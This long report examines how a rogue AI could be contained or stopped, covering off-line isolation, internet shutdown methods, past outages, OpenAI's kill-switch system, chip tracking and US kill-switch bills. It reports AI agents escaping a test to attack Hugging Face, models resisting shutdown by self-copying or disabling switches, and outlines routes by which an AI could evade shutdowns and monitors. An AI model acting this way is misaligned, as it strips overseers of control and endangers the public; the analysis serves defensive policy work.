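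Even weaker isolation has already slowed OpenAI's research. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays", including an earlier two-week pause in one type of training. Its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that a pause in training also made it lose ground to competitors, and that it does not know whether other laboratories follow comparable rules.

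Tests that use the web are another problem. OpenAI says it does not need the live internet for training or for "most evaluation", and its stored copy of the web lets agents practise browsing and using applications. But testers cannot use a stored copy to see how an agent would treat a stranger who writes back, or a shop that takes real money. A model may also detect that the web is a copy and behave differently. Anthropic found that its newer models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in an imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. It is cautious about applying either figure to real systems, because the models repeatedly wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

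A full air gap seems practical for a small number of the most dangerous experiments. Hacking tests with the AI's safeguards switched off are the obvious candidates, because the target computers can be in the same room as the AI and a few dozen people could run the tests on site. Air-gapping everything a company trains would probably slow research so much that no company would do it unless its competitors had to as well.

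### Published, stolen or deployed

Off-line containment protects outsiders only while every copy of the model stays inside. A company has to let a model out to earn money from it, and usually starts doing so well before public release. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, they can give it wider internet access and access to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. From then on, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's good behaviour.

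Publishing a model's weights ends the protection of keeping it off-line, since nobody can recall the copies. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in July 2025. Safeguards built into the model may not last either. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (August 2025) showed that further training could remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests without making it less capable.

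Theft has the same result, although isolation makes it harder. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. If the only outgoing link carried one megabit a second, copying the file would take about 93 days, and somebody might notice. But an employee could copy it to a disk and carry it out in a pocket. The thief would not be bound by the developer's rules about where the model ran.

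A developer could keep a dangerous model off-line permanently and use it only for work that people can check, such as proofs. The developer would give up most of the money the model could earn, and the protection would last only until another laboratory built a similar model and put it online. More often, containment gives the developer time to test a model before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

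## Could the internet be shut down to stop a machine spreading?

Once a rogue AI has copies on computers outside its developer's buildings, people could try to cut the network connections between those computers. This would stop the AI from copying itself across the internet or coordinating its existing copies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might cut networks worldwide at short notice: withdrawing the routes that traffic follows, switching off the system that translates domain names into addresses, and disconnecting the physical links. None of them looks reliable, although governments have cut off single countries several times, and companies have accidentally cut themselves off within minutes.

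### How traffic finds its way

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each run by a telephone company, university, business or other organisation. Suppose a student in Manchester opens the website of a university in São Paulo. The laptop has only the site's name, so it sends a request for the matching numeric address to a nearby server, called a resolver. This lookup uses the Domain Name System (DNS). If the resolver has looked up the name recently, it returns the address it stored. Otherwise it queries a root server to find the servers that handle names ending in .br, queries one of those to find the university's own name server, and gets the address from that server.

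The request then needs a route. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can deliver to, and the neighbours pass this on. The university announces its block to a Brazilian carrier, which announces that it can reach the block, and soon the routers in Manchester have at least one path to it. Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, give an example with two paths between two networks. Traffic normally takes the path that involves three networks, and if that fails, it takes the one with five.

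Networks often exchange traffic at an internet exchange point, a site where many of them connect their equipment. The request then crosses the Atlantic by submarine cable. Vermeer cites an estimate that such cables carry more than 99 per cent of traffic between continents.

### Withdrawing the routes

A network can withdraw a route announcement as easily as it can make one. The largest carriers, called Tier 1 networks, can reach the entire internet without paying anyone else to carry their traffic. Vermeer thinks that if all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

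The American government would need control of almost every Tier 1 carrier in the same short period. Nobody publishes an official list, though a government could identify the main ones by how many other networks depend on them. Several are foreign, such as Arelion in Sweden, NTT in Japan and Tata in India. If only the American carriers obeyed, the United States might cut itself off while much of the rest of the world stayed connected. Many networks also have monitoring systems that would probably treat the route withdrawals as a fault and try to reverse them.

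A carrier could prolong the disruption by continuing to announce routes that other networks had withdrawn, as one did by accident in 2020. Its neighbours tried to route traffic around it, but traffic kept flowing into its network, which could not deliver it.

Vermeer also considers the certificates, overseen by five regional registries, that show which network may announce which addresses. Networks using BGPsec, a more secure version of BGP, check these certificates and would reject a carrier's routes if someone revoked its certificate. But few networks use BGPsec. In a 2022 survey of organisations that had joined a routing-security scheme, only 15 per cent had even reviewed or tested an early version.

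Even a complete withdrawal would fail if the AI could set up its own routes through smaller carriers and private networks, and Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI probably could. For instance, if it controlled the routers of two companies with a private line between them, it could keep using that line whatever the big carriers did.

### Switching off the name system

Vermeer thinks the root servers might be an easier target. There are nominally 13, run by 12 organisations. Nine of these have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The American government runs three of the 13 through NASA, the Army Research Lab and the Defense Information Systems Agency, all listed in Robtex's *DNS Root Servers*.

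Each of the 13 is a group of machines that share an address. There are nearly 2,000 machines, so the operators would have to send the shutdown command around the world. They might also refuse. According to the root server operators' *FAQ*, they have committed to answering every valid query, and they may decline or ignore requests to block a country or a network.

Attacking the servers from outside would be difficult too. Root Server Operators' *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026) describes an attack on 23 December 2025 that flooded ten of the 13 with more than a terabit of traffic per second. The operators know of no errors that ordinary users noticed, but the attack lasted less than ten minutes, too short to show what a long outage would do. The servers also run on several operating systems and at least four name-server programs, so a single software flaw would be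 unlikely to disable them all.

A long outage would take effect slowly because resolvers store the answers to past lookups. Fewer than 1 per cent of lookups typically require a root server. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day, while the operators say that resolvers can keep root information for up to two days. These figures are compatible because, if resolvers had refreshed their information at random times, half of it would expire within a day and the rest by the end of the second day. Some resolvers would keep working for longer because their administrators keep a copy of the root file or let them use expired answers.

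An AI could do without name lookups by using numeric addresses. The Slammer worm that got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, picked addresses at random. An AI could also save the addresses it needed beforehand, since a million addresses at four bytes each take up only 4 megabytes. It could save the root file too, which is small because it mainly lists where to find the servers for about 1,500 endings such as .org and .uk. Several root servers let anyone download that file.

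Switching off the root servers may be the easiest of Vermeer's three methods to carry out, but it also looks like the least useful. It would hurt people far more than the AI, because hardly anyone knows the numeric address of a bank or a hospital.

### Cutting the cables

Disconnecting the physical links would be more thorough, but there are too many. Vermeer cites counts of 1,000 to 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disconnecting every exchange by hand would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Using explosives or cutting the power would take fewer people, but there are probably still too many exchanges to do this without other countries' help.

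A partial shutdown is more plausible. A few exchanges, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and important groups of submarine cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. But a major exchange has many redundant connections and may have no single point where someone could disconnect it. The largest internet companies also own private fibre and submarine cables that bypass the public exchanges.

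Satellite services would also keep working if a country's cables were cut, because the satellites can pass traffic to a ground station abroad. Some Iranians used the satellite service Starlink during this year's shutdowns, at considerable personal risk, according to SBS. But a single company usually controls the whole satellite network and can refuse service to one terminal or an entire country, so governments would have fewer organisations to persuade than with fibre.

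However, they might want to keep the satellites on, since repair crews could need them. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report on a Canadian outage, recommends satellites as a backup connection for remote telecommunications sites. The satellite company could restrict service to approved terminals, but an AI that had taken over a computer connected to one of them could use the satellites too.

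How much a partial shutdown would hinder an AI depends on what the AI needs to send. The speeds below are assumptions, and the times leave out the delay before a signal arrives.

| Remaining link | A 1-kilobyte order | A 10-gigabyte model | A 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre, 10 gigabits a second | Under a millisecond | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Satellite terminal, sending 20 megabits a second | Under a millisecond | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
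| Dial-up telephone line, 50 kilobits a second | 0.16 seconds | 18.5 days | 5 years |

Cutting the fastest links would make it much harder for a very large model to move. This would help against the most capable systems, although they also need something like a data centre to run on when they arrive. A small model could still spread by satellite at a useful speed, and existing copies could exchange instructions over a telephone line.

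### Why the AI would still be there

All three methods disrupt the connections between computers but leave the computers running, so a copy of the AI in a company's server room could keep using the servers and spreading through the company's internal network. Guan and colleagues' worm reached about twenty machines on a test network sealed off from the internet.

A shutdown would still make it hard for the AI to reach new victims, combine the work of distant copies, or contact the people it was paying or deceiving. But somebody would then have to remove the copies, and as Vermeer points out, they would have to organise this without the internet. Security companies, which normally send new detection rules to their customers on-line, would have to use private lines or USB drives.

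The AI could also prepare for the reconnection. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits up its weights, hides the pieces on people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When governments began relaxing the shutdown, the program would restart the AI with information about how its first attempt had failed. Governments could avoid this by keeping the network off until they had replaced the equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks they would be unlikely to do so unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival.

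### Shutdowns that have already happened

Nobody has shut down the whole internet, but the outages below show how quickly people can disconnect a country or a company, and what stops working.

| Shutdown | How it happened | Duration | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Carriers withdrew their routes on government orders | About 5 days | Direct losses of about $90 million |
| Facebook, 2021 | A maintenance command cut its internal network | About 5.5 hours | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp unavailable worldwide |
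| Rogers, Canada, 2022 | Staff deleted a filter and the main routers crashed | 26 hours | Over 12 million customers cut off; payments and emergency calls failed |
| Iran, January 2026 | The government blocked foreign traffic and much of the domestic network | About 20 days | Some telephone services also failed |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | The government blocked foreign traffic but kept domestic services | 87 days | Direct losses of $30–40 million a day |

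Egypt's government ordered an internet shutdown during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, the country's main carriers withdrew nearly all their routes within minutes, and most of Egypt became unreachable from abroad. The government could do this quickly because a handful of carriers handled almost all of Egypt's foreign traffic.

Iran has shut down its internet repeatedly, and its methods have become more selective. On 8 January 2026, again during protests, it withdrew the routes for IPv6, the newer type of internet address, at 3.19 pm. Traffic started falling steadily at 8 pm, according to Doug Madory of the network monitoring company Kentik. But Iran left about 98 per cent of its older IPv4 routes in place and blocked the traffic on them instead, which Kentik says let the authorities admit approved users and services while keeping everyone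 else off-line.

A government fighting a rogue AI might well want to keep hospitals and power companies online in the same way, through approved accounts. The AI would then have a strong reason to take over one of those accounts. It might also see the shutdown coming, because anyone can monitor BGP announcements, and Iran's announcements gave more than four hours' notice. In that time, the AI could send a copy of a small model out of the country many times.

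Observers disagree about how carefully Iran carried out the January shutdown. Filterwatch (2026), a project that monitors the Iranian internet, considers it a calculated operation. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from Georgia Tech's outage-monitoring project IODA, cites another group's view that it looked rushed. The shutdown took down the domestic network and the SIM cards of people who were supposed to keep their access, both of which had survived a shutdown in 2025. If it was rushed, even an experienced government can accidentally cut off people it meant to keep connected.

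After the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, Iran imposed a second shutdown. It lasted 2,093 hours, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks (cited in Dovhaniuk, *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*). This time, DW reported, most Iranians could still use state-controlled domestic networks. This reduced the harm to daily life, but a rogue AI already in the country could have used those networks to spread between Iranian computers.

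An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses from the shutdown at $30–40 million a day and total losses at nearly $80 million a day, according to Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*. At those rates, 87 days cost about $3 billion directly and $7 billion in all. Factnameh (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, reached a similar figure for direct losses by assuming that the digital economy accounts for 4 per cent of an economy worth $1,016 million a day. These estimates are rough, and the shutdown's effects are hard to separate from those of the war.

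Losses of $80 million a day would be about 8 per cent of Iran's output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a global shutdown that cost the same share would cost about $26 billion a day. The true figure would probably be much higher, because Iran kept its domestic networks and many richer countries depend more on foreign computing services. The damage would also grow the longer the shutdown lasted. Iran's government said in January that many on-line businesses could not survive more than three weeks without a connection.

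Iran's reconnection was slow. When access began to return in late May, devices could connect at about 86 per cent of the earlier level, but traffic was only about 40 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown*, 2026). *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026), published in December on a site openly hostile to the government, still described restricted access and higher prices. The government chose to keep many restrictions, so the slow return is a poor guide to how long a technical recovery would take.

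### Facebook and Rogers locked themselves out

On 4 October 2021 engineers at Facebook ran a command to check the capacity of the network joining its data centres, and accidentally disconnected them all. A program meant to catch such mistakes had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers lost contact with the data centres and automatically withdrew their routes, as they would if their own connection were faulty. The servers still worked, but nobody outside could reach them to look up Facebook's address.

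The engineers could not repair the network remotely because it was down and many of their diagnostic tools relied on DNS. Facebook (2021) explains that it had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to change, even with physical access.

Restarting was also risky, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and restoring it all at once could have overloaded electrical equipment. Facebook's staff had practised restoring whole regions, so they increased the load gradually without further failures. A national shutdown could cause a similar problem for the electricity grid. If 50 data centres each cut their use by 20 megawatts within a few seconds, the grid would have 1,000 megawatts too much supply.

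The outage also affected other companies. Apps and users kept retrying, and DNS resolvers had to handle 30 times as many queries as usual, according to Martinho and Strickx. A government that cut off one large company to contain an AI should expect extra traffic elsewhere.

The Rogers outage did more harm because so many essential services depended on one carrier. Early on 8 July 2022, Rogers staff deleted a filter from some routers, which then sent the main routers far more routing information than they could handle. The main routers crashed within minutes, stopping all mobile, home and business traffic. Rogers' customers included hospitals, utilities, government departments and Interac, which handles most Canadian debit-card payments.

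Many Rogers customers could not call 911, Canada's emergency number, although rival networks were working. The radio masts were still on, so most phones stayed connected to Rogers and did not search for another carrier, though some newer phones switched automatically. Rogers also could not deliver emergency alerts to its mobile customers, and took nearly four hours to tell the 911 network providers about the failure.

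The outage also cut off Rogers' own repair crews, who used Rogers phones, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors. Engineers could not reach the broken routers remotely because the network for managing them depended on the one that had failed. Without the error logs, Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. When service returned, engineers limited how quickly phones could reconnect, because millions reconnecting at once might have overloaded the network again.

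In a deliberate national shutdown, crews couldn't borrow a competitor's SIM card. They would need radios, satellite phones or a separate private network before anyone gave the order, and emergency calls would need their own route. Since 2022 Rogers has built a separate network for managing its equipment and given emergency staff backup phones. It told the Canadian regulator, the CRTC, that it had carried out everything Xona Partners recommended, according to a filing listed in the CRTC's *General Information*.

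Payments would need separate preparations. A second carrier would have helped Interac in 2022 but would be useless if every carrier shut down. Shops would need enough cash, or card terminals that could record small payments and settle them later. Neither would be easy to keep going for weeks.

### How much to cut off

A global shutdown is not feasible at short notice. It would need cooperation that governments have not arranged, and it would still leave private links and satellites working. A shutdown is more likely to succeed the smaller the area it covers.

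| What to cut off | Who has to act | Feasibility | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Carriers and governments in many countries | Not feasible now | Private fibre, satellites, internal networks |
| One country | Its government and the carriers at its borders | Feasible in hours where there are few carriers; much harder in the United States or Europe | Satellites and domestic networks |
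| One company | Its own engineers or its carriers | Feasible in minutes if the company has prepared | Private links, employees' phones, rented computers elsewhere |
| One data centre | Its operator | The easiest | An overlooked modem or maintenance link |

Cutting off a country helps most if the AI is only in that country, or has not yet reached it. It can also help when the AI is already on both sides of the border. In Matsuoka's example, two groups that infected each other kept an outbreak going that neither could have sustained alone. If the groups were two countries, cutting the links between them would reduce the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.8, and 100 infections would fall to about 11 after ten generations. But if each infected machine infected 1.2 others in its own country, the outbreak would keep growing in both countries, and cutting the links would bring little benefit.

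Gruetzemacher similarly points out that governments can disrupt an AI without a complete shutdown, though the AI would probably still spread globally. That makes selective cuts more attractive than Vermeer's drastic options. If defenders knew which networks were infected, carriers could block traffic to and from them while leaving the rest of a country on-line. But an AI that moved quickly or hid well could make the list of infected networks out of date within hours.

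Governments could prepare for larger cuts by having carriers install equipment that disconnects exchanges quickly. Vermeer writes that a physical shutdown would probably require redesigning the infrastructure in this way. But the equipment would be a target. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told CBS News that rogue agents might impersonate people and issue false commands, and a hostile state could do the same. The safest version would need staff at several carriers to confirm the order independently and then disconnect the cables by hand, which would take longer.

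For a single company or data centre, most of this equipment already exists. An operator can unplug the outside cables in a few minutes if somebody has a list of them and can get into the building when the electronic locks and the company's phones have stopped working.

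## Could the computers it runs on be switched off?

Cutting a network doesn't stop the copies of an AI running on its machines. Switching off a machine stops the copy on it, and anyone who controls the machine can usually do this easily. But the people who want the AI stopped may not control the machine or know where it is. A kill switch, a mechanism that lets an authorised person stop an AI system or its computers, therefore works best at the company that built the AI.

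### OpenAI's 35-second halt

According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the September training run in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring model had raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person had started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI attributed the delay partly to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", in a passage quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

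On 9 November the company announced a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which shares its name with the system, lists training, testing and data processing among the research work it covers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, the job gets an identifying number from Control Room.
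2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue, and only then lets the model answer.
4. After a stop order, Control Room marks the job as ended, and the engines refuse all its further requests.

An agent needs the model's output to choose its next action, so it can do nothing new once the engines stop producing that output. But a program it has already started on somebody else's computer would keep running.

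OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it constantly. The engine code has only a few versions, and every job has to use one, so a job with faulty code cannot skip the check.

A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The delay exists because the engines handle too many requests to get a fresh permission for each one, so they reuse recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, an agent could write 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for dozens of commands.

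People can take much longer than 35 seconds to give the order. Under a rule OpenAI described in early September, staff should pause any activity a monitor flags unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff broke that rule less than three weeks later. If they had followed it and Control Room had existed, the run would have stopped about 46 minutes after it went wrong (15 minutes for the alert, 30 for the review and 35 seconds for the halt). The monitoring system can now send a stop order itself when an alert is serious enough, which would remove most of the wait.

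All of this depends on monitoring that detects the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring, given ten attempts to detect each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks, caught eight of them every time and never caught 20. A fast halt would have been useless against those 20. Anthropic published the figures with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and monitoring may have improved since. OpenAI acknowledges that its own monitors work better when a model states its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

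Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI runs its public products on separate, more centralised systems and says it can already withdraw a model from them, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't say how long this takes.

### Stopping when the control link fails

If Control Room breaks down or somebody disables it, the engines reject every request until it works again. Engineers call this failing closed, and a reactor's control rods follow the same principle.

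The alternative is a switch that lets the AI keep running unless a stop order arrives. An AI could defeat that switch by cutting the link that carries the order or by overloading the computer that sends it. With a fail-closed design, either attack would stop the AI. The fail-closed design seems clearly right for training and testing dangerous models, where a false stop mainly wastes time.

A shutdown would do more harm if customers were using the model. If a hospital's software depended on it, a fault in the control system could interrupt the hospital's work, and a hostile state could try to cause that fault. A developer could compromise by letting its public models run for a fixed time, perhaps an hour, after losing contact with the control system. That would give engineers time to repair an ordinary fault, but a rogue AI could also keep running during that time.

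An AI could also try to run a copy of itself on an engine that never contacts Control Room. OpenAI says it continuously searches its research systems for such engines. The search is warranted because the agents from the Hugging Face attack also got into one of OpenAI's groups of research machines.

Companies that use agents without running the underlying model need a different type of switch. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company Salesforce that blocks the passwords and other credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account. Salesforce says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of the credentials the product manages, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords that other people had left in public.

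### Cutting off a customer or a building

If a rogue AI is running on rented computers, the cloud provider that owns them can suspend the customer's account. This can stop thousands of machines in minutes, without the customer's consent or any knowledge of how the AI works. But the provider has to know which account to suspend. An AI that expected a suspension could rent from several providers under false names, or run inside the accounts of companies it had broken into. Suspending one of those companies' accounts would also stop the company's own services.

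If the AI had taken over the management software that the provider uses to send commands, somebody would have to cut the power. Disconnecting the building from the grid would not be enough, because data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators. Staff would have to shut those down too, or go to each hall and use its emergency power-off switch, if it has one.

Cutting the power stops everyone else's work in the building and can damage data. It also leaves the AI's weights on the disks, and many servers restart their programs automatically when power returns. Engineers should therefore remove or copy the disks before anyone restores power.

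Even a model too large to run on scattered stolen machines may be spread over many computers at several sites, and Axios points out that there is "no single plug to pull". People in different companies, and perhaps different countries, would have to switch it off at nearly the same time, or the AI could move its work from one site to another.

### Finding the chips

A government must find a computer before it can switch it off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what governments would need to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence.

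Their list has six groups of measures: locating AI chips, controlling the factories that make them, monitoring what the chips do, inspecting developers, keeping models from spreading, and restricting research. They grade how ready the technology is for each measure. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype. The measures below matter most for switching off computers.

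| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Restricting chips at the data centre, for example with kill switches | High |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Controls built into the chip | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumers' computers | Low |

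The measures graded high rely on paperwork, inspectors and equipment in known buildings, while those graded low would have to work on chips whose owners are hiding them or don't want to cooperate. The grades don't account for political obstacles. Nothing technical prevents American inspectors from counting the chips in a Chinese data centre, but China would have to let them in. Barnett and colleagues call their grades preliminary. They want international tracking to begin soon because it will get harder as more chips are sold.

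Chips could be built to stop working unless their authorisation is regularly renewed. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed such an "operating license" in 2024, according to Axios. If a rogue AI ran on licensed chips, the authorities could stop it by refusing to renew the licence, even if they didn't know where the chips were. Versions of the technology exist, but the institute thinks they need strengthening against sophisticated attackers.

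A licence rule for new chips could cover most of the world's AI hardware fairly quickly. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made in any two-year period would provide about 90 per cent of the total by the end of it. But the older chips would still have as much computing power as the world had at the start of the period, and a rogue AI could use them.

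Whoever issued the licences could also switch off most of the world's AI, including the AI that defenders were using. A rogue AI that stole the issuer's signing key could authorise its own chips, and a hostile state could try to block everyone's renewals. Splitting the key among several holders, as with the shared secrets described earlier, would reduce both risks but slow down an emergency order.

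### Copies that no developer can switch off

A developer can halt a model because the developer runs it. Once somebody else has the weights, they can run the model on their own computer without Control Room's permission.

| Where the copy runs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|
| The developer's own computers | The developer |
| A customer's application that contacts the developer's model | The developer |
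| Rented computers, using downloaded or stolen weights | The cloud provider, if it knows which account |
| A private owner's computers, using downloaded weights | The owner, or the police with a warrant |
| A hostile state's data centre, using stolen weights | That state |
| Hijacked computers | Each computer's owner, who may not know about the copy |

Developers could in principle build a stop command into published weights, but it would do little good because anyone who has the file can edit it or change the software that runs it. Measures that might work have to be in place before release. Barnett and colleagues give a high readiness grade to limiting the release of open models and to giving only selected users access to dangerous ones. They give low grades to two more ambitious ideas: models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen file would be hard to use elsewhere, and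 models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

Publishing a dangerous model can also limit governments' choices later. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave home computers alone, but think this may be impossible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread. Governments would then have to either monitor home computers or accept that some copies will keep running. This is a strong argument for caution about publishing the most capable models, though it is weak for models no more capable than those anyone can already download.

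Hijacked machines, like those that Guan and colleagues' worm took over, are the hardest to switch off. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that people would "have to find all of it" before shutting it down.

Finding and switching off nearly all the infected computers may not be enough. Suppose a worm is on 20,000 computers and defenders switch off 99 per cent of them in a day, leaving 200. If that number then doubles every two days, the worm is back on 20,000 computers in about 13 days. Defenders could prevent this by also repairing the weaknesses the worm used to spread.

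An AI might also prepare for a shutdown. Semafor lists three ways a model could resist one: copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives, or disabling the switch. It reports that people have already caught models trying all three. A kill switch should therefore work without the model's cooperation, and operators should use it at the first serious sign of trouble, before the model has copied itself to computers they don't control.

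### The bills in Congress

American law does not yet require a kill switch. Three proposals reached Congress in 2026, all of them after the attack on Hugging Face.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It would cover an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing power and a company both offers it to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

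The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after determining that an incident had occurred. There are four types:

- the AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
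- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

A company that received an order would have to act "as soon as practicable", keep the weights and records, and confirm that it had obeyed, which inspectors would then check. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to keep obeying in the meantime. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI, each day's fine would equal about 15 days' revenue. For one that earns $50 billion, it would equal less than four hours' revenue, and the company might prefer to pay for a few days rather than obey.

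The bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, so the government could not switch them off itself. This limit removes one target for attackers and makes it harder for officials to misuse the power, but it also means a shutdown depends on a company whose systems the AI may have taken over.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack that inspired it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. But the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that the agents had left theirs. The bill's conditions for companies raise a similar doubt about unreleased models, which earn nothing and which nobody outside the company can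 use. One of the models in the attack was unreleased. CISA would update the definitions every year and could close this gap. It would also have to consider how companies make weights available. However the definitions changed, a company still could not switch off copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

An order would also require that an incident had already happened, whether damage, deception or loss of control. The bill asks CISA to consider gradual measures, such as slowing the model down, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. The company would have to maintain the capability to take these measures, but a credible risk alone would not trigger the emergency power.

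The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, to write standards for listing every agent on an organisation's network, checking who built it, monitoring it and withdrawing its access. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to follow these standards when they buy and use agents, according to a summary from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The summary mentions no power to order a shutdown. Better lists would still make a shutdown easier, since an organisation has to know about an agent before it can stop it. An agent that had broken in would be unlikely to register itself, but it might stand out more if all the legitimate ones were listed.

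The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that its developer controls. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill without a normal vote, a request that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that such an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy replied that another study could add delay. Tom Kean Jr introduced a House version of the Act on 24 September.

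Paul's objection is a better reason to define the systems carefully than to have no law. The thresholds in Lieu and Moran's bill would already exclude nearly all medical software. ITPro wrote in the autumn that it could be months before the president signed any of these bills. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again.

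### What would stop working

Many companies have built popular models into their everyday work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing access to a model could disrupt this work overnight, and that using an off switch too aggressively or without clear standards could do economic harm. Small companies are probably the most exposed. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, another security company, expects many of them to depend on the same few models, whereas large companies can afford several.

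This is a serious drawback, and it also affects safety, because people hesitate to use a switch that will hurt thousands of bystanders. The September run served no customers, and staff were still unsure whether to stop it. They would presumably hesitate longer to shut down a model that schedules ambulances.

Lieu and Moran's bill partly addresses the disruption a shutdown could cause. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to ensure that companies can move essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is a good substitute only if it doesn't have the same fault as the latest one. A few customers could move to a competitor's model, but if a large developer shut down its main model, its competitors might not have enough chips to serve all its customers at once.

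Barlet advises companies not to depend on a single provider and to find alternative models. Some will choose a downloaded model as their backup, since nobody can withdraw it. That is sensible for each company, but more computers will then be running models that no developer can stop. For the most important services, a better precaution is to be able to work without AI for a few days, as when Plymouth's staff ran the waterworks by hand.

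Few organisations seem ready even to stop their own AI agents. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast.

### A nuclear burst as a last resort

Suppose a rogue AI threatened human survival and had spread to more machines around the world than anyone could find. Vermeer examines whether the United States could destroy those machines by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground. Such an explosion produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area.

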